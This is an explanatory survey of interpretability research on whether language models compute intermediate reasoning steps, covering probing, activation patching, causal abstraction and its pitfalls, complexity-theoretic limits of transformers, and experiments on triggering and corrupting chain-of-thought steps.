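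The researcher compares B with other combinations of the digits, such as 3 + 1, to see whether it ranks first. The result doesn't affect the verdict, because some combinations may be easier to read than others.

To test whether the model uses B, the researcher replaces the part of the hidden state that represents B with the corresponding part from a problem where B = 3 + 4. If the model uses B, A should change from 6 to 8. However, the inserted part may also carry a copy of the 4, which the model could add to 3 itself, so the researcher first removes whatever represents the copied digit. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing B's part changed the value the model wrote for B in 30% of cases when the copy was left in, and in 2% when it was removed.

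For Ouro, this last test was inconclusive. Replacing the part for *a* + *b* moved the answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. In addition, no probe can show whether the model computed an intermediate total before reaching the answer. If Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, the intermediate total is 60, which is also the answer, 47, plus 13. If a hidden state contains the 60, the model may have computed it first, or it may have reached 47 some other way and then combined it with the 13.

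### Readable at one token and used at another

A test of whether a model uses a value is informative only if it can detect a value that the model certainly uses. Shalev Merin checked this by asking Qwen2.5-7B two-hop questions about the capital of the country where a given city is located. The model never wrote the country's name, which is the bridge entity. The questions covered 1,038 cities from 25 countries, and the model could place every city in the correct country.

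At the city's last token, replacing only the part of the hidden state that represented the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of cases. Replacing the whole state did so in 85%, and replacing a random part of the state had no effect. As with Texas in the Dallas circuit, this is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step it didn't write down.

The country could be read from the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from the twelfth layer onwards. Yet replacing the entire hidden state there changed none of the answers in the main test, and in an earlier trial it had almost no effect up to layer 20 of 28. Presumably the later layers used information from the city's token instead. By layer 24, replacing the state at the last token did change the answer, because the model had completed the second hop by then.

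A researcher who had probed only the last token would have been right that the country was present and that the model used it somewhere, but wrong about where. The test for following the operation has a similar weakness. In small networks trained on a related arithmetic task, it gave a positive result wherever the intermediate value was readable, including at several positions where the network didn't use it.

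### Testing the sub-answer again

Shalev Merin also applied these methods to the claim by Kudo and colleagues, again in Qwen2.5-7B. A standard probe read B before the chain with 64% accuracy, somewhat above the original 51%. The model also combined the digits of B's equation beyond what copies could explain. Both findings might suggest that the model had worked out B early, but the operation test gave unclear results at every position.

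The clearest result comes from problems where the model had to answer directly, without writing a chain. It got 69% of them right. If it worked out B while reading B's equation and then carried the result forward, B should be in the hidden states of the tokens between that equation and the answer. Consider two problems with the same answer:

A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 (so B = 5 and A = 6)

A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1 (so B = 4 and A = 6)

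Shalev Merin ran the first problem but replaced the hidden states at all five intervening tokens, at every layer, with states from the second. If those states carried a finished B, the model should have calculated 1 + 4 and answered 5, which is the answer to neither problem. The answer changed as predicted in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the token of the digit that differed, such as the 2 in the first problem, changed the answer in 88% to 90%.

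So the model did not carry B forward as a separate value after B's equation. It was still using the digit tokens up to about layer 22 of 28. It may have combined the digits only when it was about to answer, or it may have looked up a memorised answer for the three digits together. Either would fit the conclusion that the model doesn't derive sub-answers when it first reads the problem. The original probing method could not have established this, because the standard probe read B with an accuracy of up to 0.58 at the end of the question, where replacing the whole hidden state had practically no effect on the answer.

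This test can't show whether the five tokens carried a finished A, because both problems have the same answer and replacing one 6 with another would change nothing. A further test therefore used pairs with different answers. The model gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of them, which is clearly above zero but below the study's preset threshold of 10%. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. The model may therefore have begun to form the answer slightly early in some cases, or carried B together with the other number in A's equation.

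The test also doesn't settle the original claim, which was about what happens before the model writes a chain. In the format that Kudo and colleagues used, the chain repeats B's equation before giving its value. Shalev Merin replaced hidden states from the question in 40 pairs of problems, and the value the model then wrote for B never changed. This would happen if the model had not yet worked out B, but also if it had worked out B, ignored the result and calculated it again from the repeated equation.

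A shorter format removes that second source because the chain gives B's value without repeating its equation. In this format, replacing the hidden state at the end of B's equation in the question changed the written value in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part that represented the copied digit had the same effect, but replacing only the part that represented B changed the value in 2%. The model evidently took the digit from the question and did most of the computation afterwards. Shalev Merin concludes that these methods cannot establish whether the model also held B's value before the chain began.

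All of this retesting used one of the nine original models, one kind of problem and small numbers. The test without a chain counted only problems the model answered correctly.

### What a researcher can conclude from a probe

Suppose a probe decodes "Texas" with 95% accuracy while a model works on the Dallas question, and is equally accurate on cities left out of the probe's training data. This shows that the U.S. state is readable at that layer and token, but not that the model identified it as a step towards the capital. The researcher could also run the probe on sentences that mention Dallas without asking about its state or capital. If Texas is just as readable there, the model may recall the state whenever it encounters the city, as model A does in the earlier example.

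If the probe fails, the researcher can say that this type of probe, with this much training data, couldn't read the state. The failure is more informative if the same probe can read something known to be present at the same token, such as the name of the city, or if minimal pairs also fail.

Probe accuracy does not reliably rank locations by importance either. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve mazes by repeatedly updating two hidden states. Probes could read the path from both states, but copying one state into another run transferred the path much more effectively than copying the other. The directions the probes found had no special influence on the networks' computation.

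If changing the model's internal value for Texas changed the capital it gives, that would be evidence that the model uses the value. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, that an intervention can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route. A researcher who swaps Texas for California should therefore check that the model still completes "Dallas is a city in the country of" with the United States, and that changes of the same size in random directions don't produce "Sacramento".

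## Can an intervention show that a model follows the algorithm people had in mind?

Replacing Texas with California tests whether one internal value affects one answer. A decomposition is a larger claim about which values the model computes, what it computes them from and how it combines them. To test the whole claim, researchers use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description is true of a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about what happens inside a network.

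The researcher first writes the decomposition as a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows from the variables that determine it, then assigns each variable to its own part of the network. This assignment is necessary because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between a network and a graph under matching interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

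The researcher then performs interchange interventions, each of which copies one variable's part of the network from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. After making the same replacement in the graph, the researcher compares the two answers. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they agree:

accuracy = swaps where the network gives the graph's answer / all swaps tried

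Millière and Buckner explain that at a score of 100%, the graph exactly describes the network under these interventions, and at lower scores it does so approximately. The score needs to be compared with a baseline, because guessing would give about 50% on a yes-or-no task, and a swap that does nothing counts as a success when the base and source share a value.

### Two ways to compute (a + b) × c

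Suppose a network correctly computes (a + b) × c for small numbers. It might add first and then multiply, or it might multiply out the brackets and add the two products:

Adding first: s = a + b, answer = s × c

Multiplying out: p = a × c, q = b × c, answer = p + q

Let the base be (2 + 6) × 5 = 40 and the source (3 + 4) × 2 = 14. If the network adds first, some part of it holds 8 during the base run and 7 during the source run. Putting the 7 into the base run in place of the 8 should give 7 × 5 = 35. If the network multiplies out, some part of it holds a × c, which is 10 in the base and 6 in the source. Putting the source's 6 in place of the 10 should give 6 + 30 = 36.

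An answer of 36 would be stronger evidence than an answer of 35. The copied part might contain 3 and 4 separately, without their sum. The base run would then continue with 3, 4 and 5, and any correct method gives 35 from those numbers, including multiplying out (15 + 20). A researcher who gets 35 therefore still has to rule out copied inputs, as Shalev Merin did with digits. No combination of copied inputs gives 36. For example, replacing only a gives 45, and replacing a and c gives 18. An answer of 36 would be hard to explain unless the network had computed a × c.

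### Training a map to find the variables

Networks rarely reserve one neuron for one variable. A network might store a + b as the sum of two neurons' activations, x + y, and use the difference, x − y, for something else. The researcher can convert the pair (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), swap the first number and convert back. The conversion function is called an alignment map, and it has to be reversible.

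Nobody knows in advance which combination of neurons holds a variable, so researchers usually train the map, in a procedure called distributed alignment search. They leave the network unchanged and adjust the map until the network gives the graph's answer after each swap. They then measure accuracy on pairs they did not use in training. Because the map is trained to match the human decomposition, a sufficiently powerful map might itself learn to carry out that decomposition.

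*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three kinds of map. The simplest picks out individual neurons. A linear map forms weighted sums of neurons, as in the example with x + y. A non-linear map is itself a neural network, so it can do calculations of its own.

### Any algorithm fits any network

The paper proves that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, researchers can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

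1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite pieces of text do.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, there is some hidden state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
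5. The network solves the task.

None of these is very demanding. The researchers also prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The arithmetic example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Only the input (2 + 6) × 5 produces its particular hidden state, so a map can label that state "sum 8" even if the network never adds 2 and 6. When the researcher changes the label to "sum 7", the map can convert the new label into a hidden state that makes the network output 35. Another map can label the original hidden state "a × c = 10" and, after the other swap, return a hidden state that makes the network output 36. Both algorithms then score 100% on the same network, whatever method it uses.

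This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. If researchers use only linear maps, they assume that networks store values linearly, which may be false, but without some such limit they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows only that such maps exist. A map could amount to a lookup table too large to learn from a realistic amount of data, so the researchers tried to train some maps.

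One of their tasks was indirect object identification. In one example, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango. The next sentence begins "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, which is its only intermediate variable, and then outputs the other name. The researchers tested this algorithm on small models from the Pythia family, including untrained versions, whose random weights left them unable to do the task. With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy on these untrained models reached 100%. The untrained models had learned no method for choosing the name, so the maps must have supplied it.

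In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of items and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. For example, the answer is yes for "cat, cat, dog, dog" and "cat, dog, pig, hen", but no for "cat, cat, dog, pig". The real items were lists of four numbers. The obvious decomposition checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The most complex maps matched this algorithm to untrained networks with over 80% accuracy.

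In trained networks, the choice of map also affected where the steps seemed to happen. Linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished using the two comparisons by then. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer.

### Do linear maps avoid the problem?

The most natural response is to allow only linear maps. There is some evidence that this works, from a logical version of the (a + b) × c problem in the same paper. With "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, the two rivals are:

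(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

The researchers trained some networks to follow the first algorithm internally and others to follow the second, so they knew which algorithm each network used. Linear maps scored almost perfectly for the algorithm a network had learned. For the other algorithm, they scored about 75% in networks trained on the first and about 65% in networks trained on the second. With non-linear maps, the difference between the two algorithms' scores almost disappeared. However, the training had forced these networks to store the intermediate values in specific neurons, which made the values unusually easy for a linear map to find.

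A network that learns a task without such guidance may store values in other ways. In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers had found such representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence against the linear assumption has grown since then, and shows that even linear maps can produce false matches.

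Their simplest example is an absurd rule of grammar, under which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). No competent model of English follows this rule. But suppose that a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and no later part of the network uses it. The second determines the verb, with "is" for negative numbers and "are" for positive ones, and equals −1 for both subjects because both are singular. A map treats the sum of the two numbers as the variable to swap, and leaves their difference (the first minus the second) alone:

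| | First number | Second number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| The woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the network never uses gender that way. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map connects one direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that changes the output. The researchers trained linear maps that did this in Pythia-1B, a real language model.

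A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods included carrying the 1 as a plausible step in how models add two-digit numbers. Sutter and colleagues tested this step in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the base might be 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that only rotate the hidden state could not reliably produce such changes, but slightly more flexible linear maps could.

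By the usual standard, the second result would be evidence that Llama carries the 1. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its addition evidently depended little on them. They also moved hidden states within those two dimensions. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, while moving along a direction at right angles to it added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10. When they repeated this for a rule that the model does follow, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions were not at right angles.

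Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test isn't conclusive. Llama may also represent the carry in a non-linear form. Still, the successful swaps are poor evidence that Llama uses the carry step, which Claude 3.5 Haiku described but did not appear to use when it added 36 and 59.

In an earlier dispute over a similar issue, Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such a direction isn't necessarily misleading. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), they also argued that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls what the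 model does. That is a good defence if the aim is control. But the map in the grammar example also lets a researcher control the verb, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model chooses verbs by gender.

### Untrained networks, new names and simpler maps

Researchers can also run the same procedure on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high, it isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. Non-linear maps clearly fail this check on the task with Juana and Kristi. A 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner describe, passed it. They combined a model's representations of two stories in which different beakers had been emptied. The model's continuations then tended to fit a situation in which both beakers were empty, but the procedure did not work on a similar network with random weights.

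This check would probably not expose a parasite feature, though. An untrained network presumably has no direction that adds 10 to a sum, so the map would have nothing to connect to the carry. A low score in the untrained network and a high score in the trained one would then look like evidence of a real step.

Testing on new inputs works better in some cases. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When the researchers tested the maps on different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map was reasonably accurate. This is the best evidence in the paper that a map can depend on something the model has learned. But the hierarchical equality maps were also tested on new inputs, and they scored over 80% on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues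 tested their gender and carry maps on unseen examples too, so parasite features can also pass this check.

There is some support for preferring simple maps, because they worked better as a model learned the task. The largest Pythia model in the study, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model had any training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the linear map came close only once training was complete.

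It is hard to decide how to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no principled answer, and its researchers say they can't formally justify leaning towards the linear result. Researchers debated the same question about probes and didn't settle it. A strict preference for simple maps could also miss real steps. In the logic task, linear maps at first improved at finding one of the algorithms in the later layers and then got worse, while non-linear maps stayed nearly perfect. The network may have kept the algorithm and changed how it stored the values, though the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis.

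### Two algorithms in one small network

More than one algorithm can pass even without elaborate trained maps. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could compute it in either of these ways, among others:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

One network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search every group of neurons and every way to match them to an algorithm's variables. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. They also looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and then interpreted them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

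Many of these matches place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the totals exaggerate the problem for anyone who only wants to know which steps a network takes. But two algorithms both scored 100% on this one network, which is enough to show that a perfect score doesn't identify the algorithm. Nor was this network unusual, since fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect match when Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't reliably narrow the candidates to one.

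It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, and language models learn a great many tasks, but larger networks had more explanations than smaller ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

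*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the map between a network and an abstract model of it isn't unique. It proposes comparing simplified versions of two networks. This could show that the networks work alike without anyone naming the algorithm, but not whether either one follows a particular human decomposition.

### What a swap can refute and what it can support

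An intervention can refute a decomposition if the researcher first specifies where and how the network stores each value. Suppose the researcher claims that a network stores a + b at its tenth layer in a form that a linear map can read and change. If no linear map does better than chance at that layer, even after ample training, the claim is very probably false.

The looser claim that the network adds a and b somewhere, in some form, is much harder to refute. In the hierarchical equality task, one proposed algorithm stored a copy of the first item. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, although further experiments suggested that the hidden states did contain the item. The researchers attributed the low score to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. If researchers keep trying more powerful maps until one works, the theorem implies that they can find one that fits almost any algorithm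 that gives the right answers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recognises that whether a network implements an algorithm depends partly on which operations on the network researchers allow.

A successful swap is better evidence when nobody has trained a map to produce the predicted answer. The Dallas experiment meets this condition because Lindsey and colleagues did not train their features to make the model say "Sacramento".

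With a trained map, the researcher can at least test rival algorithms in the same way. Suppose linear maps score 97% for a + b but no better than chance for a × c, on numbers that did not appear in training. Suppose also that the a + b map fails on an untrained network, that copied inputs can't explain its success, and that removing the direction it found ruins the trained network's answers. This would be strong evidence that the network adds before it multiplies, rather than multiplying out the brackets. It would be weaker evidence against a method nobody had written down, such as estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out its last digit along another.

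## Does asking for steps change the computation?

For some problems, we can show mathematically that a model that writes out its steps must compute its answer differently from one that answers at once. The argument needs no probes or interventions because it depends only on how many operations a network can perform in sequence before it has to answer.

### Five cups and a long list of instructions

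Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and a model has to read a list of instructions for rearranging them and give the final order. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation. "Swap the first two" turns ABCDE into BACDE, and "move the first cup to the end" then gives ACDEB. The same two instructions in the opposite order give CBDEA, so the model can't find the final order just by counting how often each instruction occurs.

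A person would probably update the row after every instruction, and a model can do the same in writing. Each forward pass then only has to handle one instruction and the latest row, and a longer list of instructions takes more text. A model that answers immediately has the same number of layers however long the list is.

Instead of going through the list in order, the model could combine the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs. This would be faster, taking only 10 rounds for a list of 1,024 instructions. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

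Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, calls these two situations TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if each component can count how many of its inputs are on. In NC¹, each component has only two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the problem's length, like the number of rounds needed to combine instructions in pairs. In both classes, the number of components can grow only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the problem's length.

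According to Pan and colleagues, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, showed in 2023 that a standard transformer answering in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. In the 1980s, David Barrington showed how to translate any problem in NC¹ into a list of permutations of five items. A fixed-depth circuit that handled lists of every length could therefore solve everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuit exists. If they are right, then for any given transformer, some lists of cup instructions are too long to answer in one forward pass.

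Writing out steps removes this limit because each written row goes back into the network's first layer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, if the number of steps they write can grow polynomially with the size of the problem. Guhao Feng and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out the derivation. A transformer of fixed depth that answers directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial as these problems get longer.

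When a list is too long for a model's layers to process in a single forward pass, and the model answers correctly after writing out each row, its step-by-step computation can't be the one that runs in a single pass. The prompt made possible a procedure that the model could not have completed without writing.

A problem can look serial even if it doesn't need serial computation. One example is parity, the problem of finding out whether a string contains an even number of 1s. A person might go through the string and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, but this takes one step per character only because people read one character at a time. A TC⁰ circuit can count all the 1s at once, so the argument doesn't apply to parity, although Pan and colleagues list it as a problem that needs serial computation.

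### What the argument assumes

The most obvious assumption is that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, which nobody seems to have proved. It would be rash to take this for granted after a year in which AI systems settled several famous open problems. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than traditional ones. It gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

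The proofs also assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which is true of any real computer. A more serious restriction is that the proofs concern lists of unlimited length. They show that a given model must fail on some sufficiently long list, but that list may be longer than any the model is actually given. A network with several dozen layers might be able to complete the 10 rounds that 1,024 instructions require. Pan and colleagues cite a related proof that a transformer with enough layers can carry out a given number of written steps internally. The Dallas question has only two steps, so this theory doesn't rule out either route to "Austin".

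The limit also remains if a network runs its hidden states through the same layers several times, as Subramani believes GPT-6 Astra does. A fixed number of repetitions only makes the network deeper by a fixed amount. To remove the limit, the number of repetitions would have to grow with the size of the problem.

It also matters what the model writes. Pan and colleagues report that models solved hard problems after producing only a row of dots, and suggest that each extra token adds depth. The dots give the network more positions to compute at, which may be why they helped with some of the sums and multi-hop questions discussed earlier. But a dot can't carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, as a written row of cups can, because every dot is the same whatever the network has worked out so far. Dots therefore make the computation wider rather than deeper,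 and on this account they wouldn't help with an arbitrarily long list of permutations.

Steps can also help with problems that a network has enough layers to solve directly, because the direct solution may be very hard to learn. Pan and colleagues report theoretical work in which the number of examples needed to learn a task grew polynomially with the task's size when the training included written steps, and exponentially when it didn't. A model that needs written steps may therefore lack the right training rather than enough layers, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

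### Two routes under the same prompt

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what a step-by-step prompt changes on ordinary problems. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues did this with a Llama 2 model answering questions about chains of categories, such as "every wug is a dax, every dax is shy, Max is a wug, so is Max shy?" According to Pan and colleagues, attention heads in the early layers moved information between related categories. The model followed the written procedure while also working toward an answer directly from the question. The two routes merged in the later layers.

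When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question immediately, its computation included both a Texas step and a shortcut. The Llama 2 result suggests that asking for steps doesn't necessarily stop the model from using the shortcut. The prompt may add a second route or strengthen one that was already there. Llama 2 is an old model and the task was artificial, so it's unclear how often this happens in current models.

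Other experiments in the same survey found parts of networks that seem to specialise in using written steps. One team identified an "iteration head", an attention head that attends to the latest written step to produce the next. Another team studied models tracking a changing situation, much like the row of cups. They found neurons in the later layers that corresponded to particular states and were updated correctly even when some written steps were missing or wrong. In these models, the written steps and the internal record of the situation were partly separate, so an error in one need not have caused an error in the other.

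### Switching on written reasoning without asking for it

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a step-by-step prompt gives a model a new procedure or makes it use one it already has. They gave models 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, using one prompt that asked for the answer directly and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They split the hidden states into features, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for the Dallas question, and looked for the features that differed most between the two prompts at the first token of the reply. Then they used the direct prompt on new questions and artificially activated one of these features at that first token only.

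The table covers four of the six models. It gives the percentage of new GSM8K questions each model answered correctly and the average length of its replies in tokens.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, feature activated | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 (17 tokens) | 73.3 (83 tokens) | 79.3 (234 tokens) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 (12 tokens) | 88.8 (53 tokens) | 96.1 (268 tokens) |
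| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32 tokens) | 60.0 (141 tokens) | 61.1 (421 tokens) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 (5 tokens) | 70.9 (101 tokens) | 92.7 (181 tokens) |

Changing a single token's hidden state can't have taught the models arithmetic, so they already had the ability and the feature made them use it. This is good evidence of selection. The Qwen models reasoned in text even though the prompt included an instruction that normally prevents it.

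The feature seems to make a model start writing steps, and writing them then improves the answer in the usual way. The replies got several times longer, and the extra text was mostly intermediate steps, so the result doesn't show that the models were reasoning internally all along. He et al. describe the feature as a signal for entering a reasoning mode and found that it was most active at the beginning of a reply and then faded quickly.

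With the feature activated, Llama 3.3 70B got most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning from about 50 tokens, while explicitly asking for steps produced nearly 270. So the model can work through a problem in writing in at least two ways, one terse and one long, and people who prompt it in the usual way see only the long one.

The feature appears to represent more than the style of a worked solution. When He and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything, the feature was even less active than with the direct prompt. Requests such as "Solve carefully", which don't mention steps, activated it strongly.

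They also did the reverse, suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it followed the step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its replies became slightly longer. On a logic task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for earlier models, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%. The text still looked like extended reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because suppressing 25 features at every token could damage a model in many ways unrelated to reasoning.

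### Supplying more of the solution

If a prompt supplies steps that a model would otherwise work out, the model should have less left to do. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tried to measure this in Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on. Their measure records how far the hidden state at each layer moves from one generated token to the next:

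activity = average over tokens of the sum over layers of (layer's weight × change since the previous token)

A layer gets a larger weight if it changes the hidden state a lot compared with the layer before it. In reasoning models working on mathematics, activity was generally higher when the model went on to answer correctly. It was also higher in Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on than off.

Furuya and Tanimura then gave the model hard mathematics problems with part or all of a solution written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. One version of the prompt included the first half of the solution, another included all of it, and a third included the whole solution and the answer. Accuracy rose with each addition, and the replies became much shorter. The model evidently used the steps it was given and wrote fewer of its own.

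The hidden-state results are harder to interpret because average activity fell when the model received half the solution but returned almost to its original level when it received the full solution. Furuya and Tanimura point out that activity declined within both the correct and the incorrect answers. More answers were correct with the full solution, and correct answers tend to have higher activity, which raised the overall average. They conclude that the supplied steps replaced internal computation.

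But both groups' averages could fall even if activity didn't change on any problem. Suppose three problems have activity scores of 10, 8 and 4, and the model at first solves only the one that scores 10. The correct group then averages 10 and the incorrect group 6. If the supplied solution lets the model also solve the problem that scores 8, the averages fall to 9 and 4, though no problem's score has changed. Comparing each problem's score with and without the solution would avoid this difficulty.

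This can't explain the drop with half a solution, because that drop appeared in the overall average. The drop fits substitution, and the shorter replies are the plainest evidence for substitution. The activity measure records only how much the hidden states change, so it can't show which computation disappeared.

### Corrupting one step

A model might write steps that have little effect on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by changing one step in a model's own chain of thought, deleting everything after it and making the model continue from there. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, for example, this might mean replacing the 6 balls in the two cans with 15. If the model continues to 5 + 15 = 20, the error has affected its answer. If it still reaches 11, it has either ignored the error or corrected it.

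The study used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly in at least three steps. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, this gave 21,238 continuations on three sets of questions. One of the sets, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects.

| Questions | Gemma's original accuracy | Continuations where the error spread |
|---|---|---|
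| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder a set of questions was for Gemma, the more often a corrupted step led to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu describe this as a change from "decorative" steps to "load-bearing" ones. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Errors spread in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology and in 53.7% on global facts.

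### Is it the difficulty or the kind of error?

The comparison in the table has a weakness, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and arithmetic operations in GSM8K but inserted misleading sentences in the other two sets, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. Perhaps models are just better at ignoring wrong numbers than misleading sentences.

They therefore tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on a much harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard:

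| Kind of error | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error spread more often on the harder task. The size of the change to a number had little effect. The same misleading sentences also did more damage in BIG-Bench Hard than in MMLU, so the kind of error can't fully explain the difference between the original sets.

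In a statistical analysis of 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But the kind of error clearly matters on the harder arithmetic task, where it makes a difference of 46 percentage points. On two other tasks, involving logic and counting, changed numbers did slightly less damage than misleading sentences. Jia and Mu explain that a wrong number matters most when the task is arithmetic. The two arithmetic tasks may differ in more than difficulty, so the within-subject comparison in MMLU is useful additional evidence.

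The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that errors had spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. In many of the disputed cases, the model had ignored the error and answered correctly, but the scoring missed the correct answer because it was a word or a letter. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

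Ignoring an error is also difficult to distinguish from correcting it. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort the continuations. The share it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions. The share in which the error spread didn't depend on the wording, and the conclusions about difficulty are based on that figure.

### What a corrupted step can show

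When an error spreads, the written step has influenced the answer, so the text is part of the computation, at least once the prompt has made the model write it. When an error doesn't spread, that doesn't prove the text is decorative, because the model goes on writing after the corrupted step and still has the original question in its context. It could ignore the 15, work out again that two cans hold 6 balls, and use that figure in the next sentence. The answer didn't depend on the corrupted step, but it might still depend on the rest of the chain.

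The position of an error also affects how often it spreads. When Jia and Mu corrupted a step a quarter of the way through the reasoning, the error spread in 33.5% of continuations, compared with 22.5% when they corrupted a step three-quarters of the way through. A late error leaves the model with more correct working to rely on and fewer steps in which to use the wrong value.

Jia and Mu say explicitly that their test concerns only the text's effect on the answer, not whether the text describes the model's internal process. A model could solve an easy problem internally and then write a faithful description of how it did so, and corrupting that description wouldn't change the answer.

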